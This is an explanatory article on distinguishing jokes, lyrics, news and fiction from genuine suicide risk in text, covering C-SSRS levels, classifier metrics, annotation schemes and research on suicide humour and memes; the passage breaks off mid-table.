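# Telling dark humour, quotation and fiction from real suicide risk in text

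## What has to be told apart, and the terms needed

Suicide risk detection in text is the effort to find, among large numbers of posts, messages, school documents and clinical notes, the few that come from or describe someone in danger of attempting suicide. Software does much of the sorting, because no staff could read everything. The work is hard largely because people in a crisis share their vocabulary with comedians, songwriters, journalists and novelists. Six invented sentences give the range:

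- A joke about homework: "One more worksheet from Mr Hale and I'm going to kill myself lol."
- A song lyric: "'Let me fall asleep and never wake', can't get this chorus out of my head."
- A news report: "The coroner ruled on Tuesday that the councillor's death was a suicide."
- A character in a story: "'I am tired of being alive,' said the lighthouse keeper, and she went back to her soup."
- A past crisis: "I tried to end my life ten years ago, and I'm so glad I'm still here."
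- A present disclosure: "I keep thinking about killing myself and I haven't told anyone."

Most people would worry about the last writer but not the first. To build a program that makes the same distinction, designers have to decide whether it should assess the purpose of the text, the risk to its author, or the possible harm to its readers.

### Three questions that systems often merge

A text's function is what its writer is using it to do: joke, quote, report, narrate, remember or disclose. Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, sorted 3,202 tweets into 12 categories, largely by function. Their scheme would put the past crisis under "coping" and the present disclosure under "suicidal ideation and attempts". Fiction goes into a residual category for other talk of actual suicide. Jokes, metaphors and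 messages whose sincerity the annotators (the people who label the texts) could not judge count as "off-topic". Setting aside the unclear messages suits a study of what Twitter users see, but a system meant to find people in danger would lose the doubtful cases that are worth a second look.

The function of a text, such as joking, quoting or reporting, is only evidence of whether its author is at risk. Someone in real trouble can joke about homework, or quote a lyric because it fits how they feel. Someone writing about a past crisis may sound well, but a history of attempts is among the most prominent risk factors for suicide. A news report about a suicide contains almost no information about the journalist's own risk.

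Harm to readers is a separate question from risk to the author. In *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had medical experts grade 452 Korean online posts by their likely effect on viewers, as illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless or unrelated to suicide. They describe a grey area that includes quotations, memes, art, vivid personal accounts and memorial pages, any of which may comfort one reader and trigger another. News reports may matter most for readers. Metzler and colleagues summarise research in which suicides rose after coverage of celebrity suicides (the Werther effect), while stories of hope and recovery may protect readers (the Papageno effect). They also mention preliminary evidence that personal accounts of suicidal thoughts may be protective, even those that express no hope. A platform that deletes a disclosure of current suicidal thoughts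 to protect its readers could therefore fail the author without helping anyone else.

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, write that researchers use "suicide content detection" for both the grading of content and the grading of authors, although the two are "not interchangeable constructs". Datasets blur other distinctions too. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), two coders divided posts into "suicidal" and "non-suicidal", and the suicidal class covered overt intention, concrete planning and discussion of past attempts, so a post about a past attempt gets the same label as a plan for tonight. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, gave annotators seven classes, including "evidence of possible suicidal intent", campaigning, condolence and flippant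 reference. Annotators could choose several classes, but the researchers then kept the majority choice, so the scheme has no good label for a flippant tweet by someone who means it.

### Ideation, intent, plan and attempt

Clinicians distinguish between terms that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life, from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Some official definitions are narrower. *Definitions*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives "thinking about, considering, or planning suicide", which arguably leaves out the bare wish to be dead.

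Suicidal intent is narrower than ideation, which can occur without it, as when someone has intrusive thoughts of suicide but no wish to die. The *Self-Directed Violence Classification System*, a US scheme developed in collaboration with the CDC, requires evidence of intent that a person wishes to die, means to kill themselves and understands the probable consequences. It also allows intent to be recorded as "undetermined", which a two-class dataset does not. A plan is a set of worked-out details. An attempt is a non-fatal, potentially self-injurious act with any intent to die, whether or not it causes injury. "Suicidality" is a loose term for all of these, and CDC guidance reproduced by the Indian Health Service recommends replacing it with "suicidal thoughts and suicidal behavior".

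The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) puts these distinctions in order. Posner and colleagues (2011), in *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, describe five levels of ideation:

1. a wish to be dead
2. thoughts of killing oneself, with no method in mind
3. thoughts that include a method, without intent to act
4. some intent to act, without a specific plan
5. intent with a specific plan

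Separate items cover how intense the thoughts are (how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can control them) and what the person has done. Behaviour ranges from preparation, through attempts that the person broke off or someone else interrupted, to actual attempts. *Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale Scoring and Data Analysis Guide*, by Nilsson, Suryawanshi and colleagues, classes levels 4 and 5 as serious ideation. Posner and colleagues found some evidence for this threshold among 124 adolescents in treatment after a recent attempt or interrupted attempt. Those who had ever reached level 4 or 5 had about three times the odds of another attempt during the study (odds ratio 3.26). The size of the effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 10.45), and the finding covers only repeat attempts by teenagers.

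The C-SSRS is an interview, which Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* presents as a series of plain questions that anyone can ask. In the short version for general practice, the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Primary Care Screen with Triage Points*, the interviewer first asks whether the person has wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves in the past month. If the person has thought about killing themselves, the interviewer asks about method, intent and plan before turning to past behaviour. Otherwise, the interviewer skips to past behaviour. Levels 1 and 2 call for a referral, level 3 for a consultation with a mental health worker and possibly safety precautions, and levels 4 and 5 for both the consultation and the precautions. A suicidal act within the last three months is treated like level 4 or 5, and an older one like level 3.

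Someone reading a post cannot ask the follow-up questions that a C-SSRS interviewer would. The present disclosure reaches at least level 2, but whether it belongs at 3, 4 or 5 depends on the answers to those questions. The past crisis counts as behaviour from more than three months ago, with current ideation unknown. Researchers who apply the scale to posts have to fill such gaps by judgement, which shifts the scale's boundaries. Krishnan and colleagues had a psychiatrist classify 516 posts from a Reddit suicide forum as Indicator, Ideation, Behavior or Attempt. Their "Behavior" includes thinking about a method, which the C-SSRS counts as ideation, while their "Ideation" includes hopelessness and feeling like a burden. A label "grounded in the C-SSRS" can therefore mean something a C-SSRS interviewer would not recognise. Krishnan and colleagues state that the labels record an expert's reading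 of one post, without interview, history or outcome, and do not measure suicide risk.

### What a classifier does

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category. Usually it computes a score, for example between 0 and 1, and flags texts that score above a threshold set by its operator. If the homework joke scores 0.6, the classifier flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Several thresholds make a graded scale. Krishnan and colleagues divided the self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to get their four levels. Such a score reflects how closely a text resembles texts that people labelled in a certain way, not the probability that its author will attempt suicide.

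Early systems matched keywords. Burnap and colleagues built one keyword list by having annotators answer "Is this person suicidal?" about 1,800 posts, ranking the phrases that distinguished the suicidal posts, and having two suicide researchers cut the top 500 to 62. Of their three published examples, "kill myself" matches the homework joke and "asleep and never wake" matches the lyric, but none matches the present disclosure. They used the list to collect tweets, then sorted them more finely with a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise the words, grammar and emotional terms associated with each class. In *Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2021) trace the later move to neural networks, which learn their own features, and warn that these models sometimes pick up statistical clues and miss what the person intends. Language models are first trained on large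 amounts of general text and use the surrounding words as context for each word. In the study by Metzler and colleagues, one such model, BERT, correctly separated tweets about actual suicide from off-topic ones about 88% of the time. Newer large language models can classify text from a written description of the categories, without labelled examples.

### How to read the scores

Suppose annotators have read 1,000 messages and found signs of risk in 50. A classifier flags 100 of the 1,000:

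| | Risk, by annotators' labels | Harmless, by annotators' labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 60 harmless messages with a flag are false positives, and the 10 risk messages without one are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that were correct (40 of 100, or 40%). Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of risk messages that the classifier flagged (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it did not flag (890 of 950, or about 94%). The base rate is the share of all screened messages that are risk messages, here 5%. At a lower base rate, the same recall and specificity would give lower precision.

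Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, comes to 93% here. That sounds impressive until one notices that a program that never flags anything would score 95%. For this reason researchers prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.53, below the ordinary average of 0.60, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures. F1 does not count the 890 harmless messages that the classifier correctly left unflagged. It also gives precision and recall equal weight, which few users of these systems would choose. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall, and lowering it does the reverse.

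When there are more than two categories, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the plain average, called macro F1. The choice of categories can change how well a system appears to perform. OpenAI's moderation service reached an F1 of 0.860 when Krishnan and colleagues tested only whether it could pick out the more severe posts, but a macro F1 of 0.395 across all four severity levels. The best language model working from a clinical prompt reached a macro F1 of 0.562 on the four levels. One psychiatrist wrote the rubric, the labels and that prompt, which probably favours the prompted model. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the 0.860 doesn't show how the service would handle the homework joke.

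All these figures take the annotators' labels as the truth. Kappa measures how far annotators agree with one another beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far agreement between annotators exceeds chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of the same 100 messages as risk and agree on 90 of the 100. Two people who each marked 10% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. For graded labels, weighted kappa penalises a disagreement of three levels more than a disagreement of one. Annotators with a high kappa apply a rule in the same way, but they can still share a mistake.

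### Who uses these systems

Social platforms want to keep harmful material from spreading, and Park and colleagues designed their five levels for that purpose. A moderator checks anything in the top three levels, reports illegal content to the police and the host site, and reports harmful content only to the site. Platforms may also want to reach a user in distress, which is a different task and requires an estimate of the author's risk.

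Hospitals want to know which patients to assess, and how urgently. Staff can ask a patient the C-SSRS questions directly, so software is mainly useful for searching records that nobody has time to reread. In a clinical note, a nurse or doctor is writing about a patient, so the risk to assess is the patient's, not the writer's. High recall is important because a missed patient can die, but frequent false alarms wear out the staff who have to answer them.

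Schools that use monitoring software want early warning of suicide risk from what pupils type on school accounts. Much of that text is coursework, which routinely mentions the suicides of fictional characters and historical figures. The alerts often go to a teacher or administrator with no clinical training.

Chatbot companies have to judge suicide risk during a conversation. OpenAI has reported that more than 1.2 million users a week have conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, according to Krishnan and colleagues. Since January 2026, a California law has required companies that run companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation using evidence-based methods and to direct users who express it to crisis services. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a classifier that flags both possible suicidal ideation and fiction centred on suicide, and either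 one triggers a banner with helplines. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the banner also appears for users who ask how to help someone else. The company deliberately doesn't separate function from risk here, because an unneeded banner does a novelist very little harm. That approach would be much harder to justify in a system that sends police to someone's home.

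## What a joke about suicide says about the person making it

Systems that classify suicide-related text usually treat jokes as harmless, which in practice means assuming that the person joking is safe. Jokes are also a large share of the text these systems process. Of the tweets Burnap and colleagues used to train their classifier, 30% were labelled "flippant reference to suicide", against 13% for possible suicidal intent. In *I just might kill myself*, Spates, Ye and Johnson analysed 4,524 Twitter messages and judged most of them non-threatening, although expressions of "wanting to die" were frequent. In both studies, people who had never met the writers judged the messages from the text alone. They may have been right about nearly every message, but they could not check.

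Suppose three pupils post the joke about Mr Hale's worksheet in identical words. Aisha has never thought about suicide and is complaining about homework. Ben thinks about it most weeks, and joking makes the thoughts easier to bear. Cara has told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and half hopes that a friend will ask if she means it. If the friend looks alarmed, she can point to the "lol" and say she was only joking. The same person could joke for Ben's reason one evening and Cara's the next, or for both at once.

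### Who makes the jokes

Hart and Richman (2020), in *Why Do We Joke about Killing Ourselves?*, tested whether people with suicidal thoughts joke about suicide more. They asked 133 students at a small university in the American Midwest how often they had felt suicidal in the past six months. The students also rated how far they agreed with 21 statements the researchers had written about joking, such as one about cheering oneself up with jokes about depression or suicide. Students with more suicidal thoughts tended to joke about suicide more. The link was moderate (standardised coefficient 0.39, p < .001) and accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in joking.

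Most of the students had low scores for suicidal thoughts, so the result depends heavily on a minority. They answered only once, so we can't tell whether the thoughts led to the jokes, the jokes contributed to the thoughts, or something else encouraged both, such as friends who dwell on dark subjects. The scale also measures a habit of joking, whereas a classifier often has only a single post to go on.

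Hart and Richman's theory of why the link exists resembles Cara's case. Suicidal people face stigma, so they might use humour to hint at their thoughts without the exposure of saying them plainly. If so, the researchers reasoned, students with more stigmatising attitudes should joke more. They didn't (coefficient −0.05, p = .60), and students with more suicidal thoughts held less stigmatising attitudes than the others. But this was not a very good test of the theory, because the researchers measured stigma by asking whether words like "immoral" and "cowardly" describe people who kill themselves. They did not ask whether the students feared being judged by their friends, which is what would make Cara cautious.

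### Who enjoys the memes

Many jokes about suicide are now memes, captioned images that users copy, alter and share. Akram, Drabble and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory study on the role of emotion regulation in perceived valence, humour*, showed memes to 43 people with marked symptoms of depression and 56 people with few or none. Sixteen of the memes were about depression, including suicide and hopelessness, and 16 were ordinary jokes. On a five-point scale, the depressed group rated the depressive memes funnier (3.81 against 2.78) and were more willing to share them (3.17 against 2.01). Both differences are large, at 1.08 standard deviations. The groups did not differ on the ordinary memes.

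The study's design explains part of the gap. Akram and colleagues left out 55 people with scores in the middle, and comparing the two extremes makes a link look stronger than it would across a whole population. They also measured depression, which many people have without thinking of suicide.

A larger survey with a closer measure of risk gave a different answer. Govorov, Solondaev and Ivanova (2025), in *Perception of depressive and suicide memes with different types of punchlines*, recruited 520 Russian speakers, many of them through online communities that joke about mental illness. The researchers grouped them by more than 20 characteristics, including depression, self-harm and past suicide attempts. The 188 people in the higher-risk group had about five times the odds of reporting an attempt. Everyone rated 38 memes for funniness from 0 to 7:

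| Type of meme | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of depression or suicide | 2.82 | 2.87 | .877 |
| Hostile or indifferent to the suicidal person | 2.82 | 2.32 | .006 |
| Alternatives to suicide | 2.34 | 1.96 | .028 |
| Unrelated to either | 3.09 | 2.45 | .001 |

The two groups found memes that joked about the idea of suicide equally funny, so whether a person laughs at one is almost no help in telling which group they belong to. But higher-risk participants liked these memes best and found everything else less funny than the lower-risk participants did, while lower-risk participants preferred the unrelated jokes. Age may explain part of this difference, since the higher-risk group was on average eight years younger. Recruitment probably matters too, because people from dark-humour communities are likely to enjoy dark humour whatever their state of mind,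 and the invitation advised anyone who found it strongly offensive not to take part.

Other samples seem to divide more sharply. Govorov and colleagues and *What Do You Meme?* (Chen, Robinson and Conway, 2025) both summarise a survey by Nicomedes and colleagues (2024), which found that people with suicidal ideation tended to see suicide memes as amusing or soothing, while people without it mostly reacted badly. Govorov and colleagues also describe a 2019 survey of 461 people by Kostyukhina and Kholmogorova, in which about 70% of young people with strong suicidal tendencies preferred suicide memes to all other humour. Only about 6% actively searched for them. All of these studies are about audiences, and people can enjoy suicide memes without posting them.

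Chen and colleagues compared 1,967 memes from a Reddit forum devoted to suicide memes with 2,380 from a general meme forum. The suicide memes had fewer and smaller faces, less varied colour and sharper images. Their captions were longer and contained more words of sadness, fear and anger. The researchers suggest that the lack of faces might reflect isolation, but this is a guess, because a poster may have reused a picture that someone else made. The difference in vocabulary is partly due to the general forum's rules, which forbid any mention of suicide. Chen and colleagues had no clinical information about anyone who posted, so the features describe a genre of meme and may have little to do with the mental state of the people who post it.

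They also used a computer to sort 6,823 comments on the suicide memes into 73 topics, and kept the 14 that concerned memes or humour. Most were favourable, with commenters laughing, thanking the poster, or writing that the meme described their own lives. The two topics with negative reactions contain 91 of the 1,404 comments in the 14 topics, and some of those, such as complaints of feeling "attacked" by a meme, may be jokes about recognising oneself in it. Users who found the memes upsetting had presumably left the forum or never joined. For assessing risk, the important comments are those that say a suicide joke describes the commenter's own life, because they disclose something personal even if the tone is light.

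### Humour as protection

Many people see joking as a healthy way to deal with pain, and some evidence supports this view, though most of it concerns humour in general. Researchers often use a questionnaire that distinguishes four styles of humour. Affiliative humour amuses others and strengthens friendships, self-enhancing humour helps a person stay cheerful in difficulty, aggressive humour puts other people down, and self-defeating humour wins laughs at the joker's own expense. Hart and Richman cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies with 12,734 participants, in which people who used more self-enhancing humour had less depression and people who used more self-defeating humour had more. They also describe the first study of humour styles and suicidal ideation, in which Tucker and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern but with weak correlations. A later study by Meyer and colleagues (2017)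 also linked self-enhancing humour to lower suicidality, but found no statistically significant link between self-defeating humour and suicidality.

Studies disagree about whether self-defeating humour is a bad sign. *Rumination, Suicidal Ideation, and the Mediating Effect of Self-Defeating Humor* (2014) found more suicidal ideation among people with this style of humour, and proposed that their jokes are a sociable form of brooding in which they keep returning to the same flaws. In *Grit, humor, and suicidal behavior*, Kaniuka, Oakey-Frost and colleagues (2020) found that British adults who used more self-defeating humour reported fewer suicidal thoughts and behaviours, but they found no such link among Americans. Most of this research uses students, which is why Drake and Sears (2024), in *Do humour styles moderate the association between hopelessness and suicide ideation?*, recruited 554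 people from the wider community alongside 208 students. A classifier that treated self-mockery as a warning everywhere, or as a reassurance everywhere, would be relying on a relationship that may change direction between countries.

In a preliminary study of 76 students, Hart and Richman found that suicide joking correlated with self-defeating humour (r = 0.50) and aggressive humour (r = 0.48), but had almost no relationship with the protective styles, affiliative humour (r = 0.06) and self-enhancing humour (r = 0.01). They had written some of the questionnaire's statements to describe friendly or comforting suicide jokes, but the answers did not separate into styles. This is some evidence against the idea that Ben is joking to cope with a bad week, although 76 students is a small sample for ruling it out.

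Akram and colleagues are more hopeful about coping, arguing that depressive memes may help people make light of a bad experience and feel less alone. Their depressed participants were more likely than the others to think that such memes would make a depressed person feel good (2.79 against 2.19 on a five-point scale), but their average was still below the midpoint, and they gave ordinary memes 3.20. They found the depressive memes funny but did not, on average, agree that they would help. *Exposure to Depression Memes on Social Media Increases Depressive Mood* (2022) found that looking at depression memes worsened people's mood. Immediate mood is a limited test of coping, since a meme might lower someone's mood for an hour and still help them feel understood, but the result makes it hard to assume that the memes are soothing.

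It is also hard to tell whether humour protects people or whether they joke because they feel better. Someone who is recovering may regain the ability to joke about hardship. Govorov and colleagues found that their higher-risk participants relied less on humour to cope than the lower-risk ones did, but either explanation would produce that difference.

### Humour as concealment

A joke can also hide suicidal thoughts, or disclose them in a form that the speaker can take back. Hart and Richman suggest that a suicidal person may joke to see how others react before deciding whether to speak openly. Several suicide prevention organisations list such jokes among the warning signs in young people. Hart and Richman cite estimates that about 80% of people who attempt or die by suicide show warning signs beforehand, which often include talking or joking about their own death. Because that figure covers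 only people who came to harm, it doesn't show how many others make similar jokes and never do. An operator would need to know that before treating a joke as a sign of risk.

Cultural studies of suicide memes offer two compatible readings. Perez (2019), in a thesis, saw the memes as expressions of an "anti-future" attitude. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) cites Smith and Linker (2021), among others, for the point that people often take suicide jokes as dark humour or hyperbole. If audiences expect exaggeration, friends can easily miss that a person means it, and so can software, which tends to underrate the severity of figurative memes.

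A joke may hide real suicidal thoughts better when people are used to hearing such jokes. In *Meme culture and suicide sensitivity*, Weiser and Alam questioned 51 people before and after they viewed memes. According to Chen and colleagues, Weiser and Alam concluded that suicide memes might make people less sensitive to suicide. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence, but a friend who has seen many suicide jokes may be less likely to ask Cara about hers.

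The survey evidence cannot show how often concealment happens. A questionnaire can show that people with suicidal thoughts make more jokes, but people like Ben and people like Cara would both contribute to that result. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted a particular joke to do, then follow them to see whether they told anyone, sought help or got worse.

### The phrase and the tone

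We may learn more about a person from the wording of a post than from its tone. Sueki surveyed young Twitter users in Japan and compared their suicide-related tweets with their history of suicidal behaviour. As Burnap and colleagues summarise the results, users who had posted phrases such as "want to commit suicide" were much more likely to have ever attempted suicide. The link was weaker for "want to die", and they think this may be because people use that phrase flippantly after a bad day.

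The survey in *Expressions of “Ikizurasa” in Posts on X (Formerly Twitter) in Japan* also found a weaker but significant association between posting "want to die" and suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The looser phrase therefore carries some information, even though many people use it lightly. But the survey was cross-sectional, and a lifetime attempt may have happened years before the tweet. It identifies people with a history that raises their risk, but cannot show that a tweet came before an attempt. The phrases were also Japanese, and English speakers may use the translations more or less casually.

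*Covariance in diurnal patterns of suicide-related expressions on Twitter*, by Fahey, Boo and Ueda, compared six years of Japanese tweets containing "kietai" ("I want to disappear") with the times of recorded suicides instead of relying on self-report. Among younger people, the two rose and fell together over the day, so a word that many users write flippantly can still track suicide across a population. The pattern cannot identify which of the people tweeting at a given hour are in danger, and the people who died may not have tweeted at all.

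### What a system may infer from a joking tone

A joking tone is decent evidence that the writer is joking and poor evidence that the writer is safe. Take an invented school of 1,000 pupils, 50 of whom currently have suicidal thoughts. Suppose that 60% of those 50 make jokes about suicide, as do 30% of the other 950:

| | Jokes about suicide | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
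| No suicidal thoughts | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 315 | 685 | 1,000 |

About 10% of the jokers have suicidal thoughts, compared with 3% of the other pupils. Jokers are therefore roughly three times as likely to have them, a difference in the direction Hart and Richman's survey would predict. A school that called in every joker would still mostly interview pupils like Aisha, because nine in ten have no such thoughts. But ignoring the jokers would miss 30 of the 50 pupils who do.

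The true proportions are unknown, and they surely differ between a class of 14-year-olds and a forum for suicide memes. Existing studies support a modest rule that a joking tone should not cancel other evidence. If a pupil writes "I haven't wanted to be here for weeks lol", the statement deserves the same attention as it would without the "lol". When a system has only a joke to judge from, a high risk score would be as unjustified as a score of zero.

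Several posts are more useful than one, partly because Hart and Richman measured a habit of joking rather than single jokes. If Cara's worksheet joke is her fifth in two weeks, and the other four are about how nobody would notice if she were gone, someone who knows her should ask how she is.

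## Choosing labels and getting annotators to agree

Before a program can learn to tell a joke about homework from a disclosure of current suicidal thoughts, people have to choose labels and apply them to examples of both. Annotators can mark each text as suicidal or not, grade how worrying it is, or classify it by type, such as news, condolence or joke. Researchers tried all of these on Twitter posts between 2015 and 2022. The classifiers they trained are now obsolete, but anyone building a newer system faces the same choice of labels and the same disagreements among annotators.

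### From two classes to levels of concern

For *Detecting suicidality on Twitter* (O'Dea, Wan and colleagues, 2015), five researchers, three from mental health and two from computer science, first sorted 100 tweets as "concerning" or "not concerning". The tweets varied more than two classes allowed, so the researchers switched to three levels and tried another 100, but their instructions were too vague and didn't account for song lyrics or slang. The third version defined a "strongly concerning" tweet as a convincing display of serious suicidal ideation and a "safe to ignore" tweet as one that gave no reasonable evidence of risk. Coders put any tweet they were unsure about into "possibly concerning".

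The final instructions included rules for joking. Coders were not to label a threat that depended on some event as strongly concerning unless the event was itself a risk factor, such as bullying. But they could still put a tweet containing "lol" at the top level if the rest of it was convincing.

Of the 1,822 tweets the coders could use, 14% were strongly concerning, 57% possibly concerning and 29% safe to ignore. The large middle level is a weakness because it includes both tweets with mild signs of risk and tweets the coders could not interpret, so a moderator cannot know which kind they have received. The two coders who read each tweet agreed 74% of the time (average kappa 0.55), and all the coders found the task difficult. Agreement was lowest, at 64%, for "safe to ignore", the level for tweets that nobody will look at again.

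O'Dea and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 53% for strongly concerning tweets, so it missed nearly half of them. Their abstract says it correctly identified 80% of these tweets, but that figure is its precision.

Grades are useful when an operator wants a different response for each level. Krishnan and colleagues call their label a proxy for how intense a response the post warrants. But a grade doesn't record the reason for it. A news report, a novel and a joke can all be "safe to ignore", so when a classifier gets one of them wrong, its designers can't tell from the grades which kind of text is causing the errors.

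Labels for kinds of talk keep that information. The table shows where the six example sentences would probably fall in O'Dea's three levels, the seven classes that Burnap and colleagues used and the 12 categories that Metzler and colleagues used:

| Example | Three levels of concern | Seven kinds of talk | Twelve kinds of talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework joke | Safe to ignore, or possibly concerning | Flippant reference | Off-topic |
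| Song lyric | Safe to ignore | None of the above | Off-topic |
| News report | Safe to ignore | Reporting of suicide | Suicide cases |
| Character in a story | Safe to ignore | None of the above | Other talk of suicide |
| Past crisis | Possibly concerning | No clear place | Coping |
| Present disclosure | Strongly concerning | Possible suicidal intent | Suicidal ideation and attempts |

Every annotator can label the disclosure of a current crisis. The sentence about a past crisis is much harder to label, because O'Dea's instructions list a previous attempt as a sign of strong concern, but the writer is glad to be alive.

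Designers also have to decide whether to label posts or people. Krishnan and colleagues labelled single posts because moderation software scores one message at a time. Other researchers label a user based on everything that person has written in a forum, which is closer to what a clinician would want. A classifier trained on one kind of label can do badly at predicting the other, since a high-risk user may write many harmless posts.

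### Seven classes and their errors

Burnap and colleagues drew 1,000 tweets from early 2014, 800 from a search for suicidal phrases and 200 from a search for the names of people whose suicides were in the news. At least four paid online crowd workers labelled each tweet. The researchers kept the 816 tweets for which at least 75% of annotators agreed on the main class.

They then trained a classifier on nine tenths of the tweets, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. A table that sets the annotators' labels against the classifier's is called a confusion matrix. The published one covers 601 tweets, and with five of the seven classes merged it looks like this:

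| Annotators' label | Classifier: possible intent | Classifier: flippant | Classifier: anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible intent | 58 | 15 | 5 | 78 |
| Flippant | 11 | 143 | 23 | 177 |
| Anything else | 21 | 39 | 286 | 346 |
| Total | 90 | 197 | 314 | 601 |

The classifier found 58 of the 78 tweets showing possible intent, a recall of 74%. It labelled another 15 flippant, so a system that ignored tweets it labelled flippant would have missed them. It labelled only 11 of the 177 flippant tweets as possible intent.

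The classifier labelled 90 tweets as possible intent and was wrong about 32 of them, for a precision of 64%. Twenty of these 32 false alarms came from "none of the above", a class that included a good deal of general self-doubt, and fewer came from flippant tweets. Burnap and colleagues attribute the errors on possible intent largely to confusion with flippant tweets, which is true of the tweets the classifier missed but not of its false alarms.

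Burnap and colleagues next ran the classifier on 1.88 million tweets, posted over a year and probably from England, each containing one of their suicidal phrases. It labelled 48% of them flippant and 5.7% as possible intent. The 48% is not a reliable measure of how much people joke, because no person read most of those tweets. It is also not comparable with the 30% in the labelled sample, because a fifth of that sample came from searches for the names of the dead, where jokes are presumably rarer.

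The 5.7% should be read with even more caution. In the matrix, the classifier wrongly labelled 32 of the 523 other tweets, or about 6%, as "possible intent". At that error rate, it would have put about 6% of the year's tweets in this class even if all of them had been harmless. A two-class version did better when checked, with annotators confirming 240 of the 282 tweets it labelled suicidal. But this check also left out the tweets the annotators could not agree on.

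### What happens to the disputed texts

Burnap and colleagues took two further samples of 2,000 tweets from the year's collection. When annotators only had to say whether the person was suicidal, 1,731 tweets reached the 75% threshold. With seven classes, only 1,121 did. Just two annotators agreed on another 805, and none agreed on the remaining 74. More detailed labels give designers more information about each text, but annotators are more likely to disagree when they have more classes to choose from.

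In the seven-class sample, the classifier found 111 of the 170 tweets that annotators labelled as possible intent. This recall of 65% was nine points below the original recall. Burnap and colleagues describe it as within 1% of the original result, but the original figure it is close to is the precision of 64%.

Both recall figures leave out the disputed tweets, which are probably the hardest for a classifier as well as for people. Suppose researchers could find out what all 2,000 writers meant. If the classifier labelled 70% of the 1,121 agreed tweets and 40% of the other 879 correctly, its overall accuracy would be 57%, but researchers who tested it only on the agreed tweets would report 70%. A deployed system has to handle both kinds, because nobody can remove the ambiguous messages beforehand.

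Dropping disputed texts can also remove the cases that matter most. Liu, Homan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media*, asked five crowd workers to put each of 2,000 tweets into one of four classes. All five agreed on only 415 tweets, and they agreed much less often on worrying tweets than on harmless ones. Of the 173 tweets that the majority vote classed as "suicidal thoughts", 12 were unanimous, compared with 296 of the 1,039 classed as using suicide words about something else.

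Two of the researchers then labelled the 1,585 tweets on which the crowd workers had disagreed. They agreed on 1,042 of them, with a kappa of 0.52. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of the data and recommend using only the tweets on which either all five workers or both experts agreed. This set leaves out 27% of the tweets but 57% of the suicidal ones, which fall from 157 to 68. The classifier trained on it scored best in cross-validation, but each classifier was tested on tweets from its own set, so this one had the clearest examples and therefore the easiest test.

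Researchers discard difficult texts at other stages too, where a reader is less likely to notice:

- Before labelling. In *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation*, researchers searched for suicidal phrases and had a psychiatrist check the results, but did not search for "I want to die" because people often use it when embarrassed. A sincere tweet with no other matching phrase could therefore go unread, although surveys in Japan have linked similar words to past attempts.
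- In the definition. For *Exploring Behavior of People with Suicidal Ideation*, three researchers kept only comments that stated suicidal ideation explicitly. They discarded ambivalent ones, such as those from people who wanted neither to live nor to die, and reached a kappa above 0.8.
- After labelling. The researchers behind *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021) had 500 labelled users, including some who used at-risk language without active symptoms. They removed that group, which left 448 users and a clearer gap between supportive users and suicidal ones.

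Each choice may suit its own study, but the resulting score applies only to the texts that remain. Later users of a dataset may not know which texts were removed. Chiroma and Haig, in *Disambiguation of features for improving target class detection from social media text*, used data from Burnap's team in which the 75% rule had reduced about 2,000 tweets to 1,064. They merged the seven classes into two, with 159 suicidal tweets and 905 others, including the flippant ones. It makes sense to collect finer labels first because merging them later is easy, while splitting merged classes would require new annotation.

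A better way to handle disagreement is to keep every annotator's vote. Designers can then report separate scores for texts the annotators agreed on and texts they didn't, and an operator can send the disputed texts to a person for review.

### Calculating agreement on what is serious

Metzler and colleagues arranged most of their 12 categories by the type of message (a personal story, a news report, an appeal) and by whether it focused on suffering or on ways of coping. They added a category for personal accounts of suicidal thoughts with no hint of hope after two of the researchers had read several hundred tweets and found that such accounts fitted none of the existing categories.

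Two coders applied the finished scheme to 750 new tweets. With the categories grouped into six, they reached a kappa of 0.70. When the question was only whether a tweet was about actual suicide or belonged in "off-topic" with the jokes and metaphors, kappa fell to 0.44. The published precision and recall figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Coder 2: actual suicide | Coder 2: off-topic | Total |
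|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: actual suicide | 677 | 21 | 698 |
| Coder 1: off-topic | 29 | 23 | 52 |
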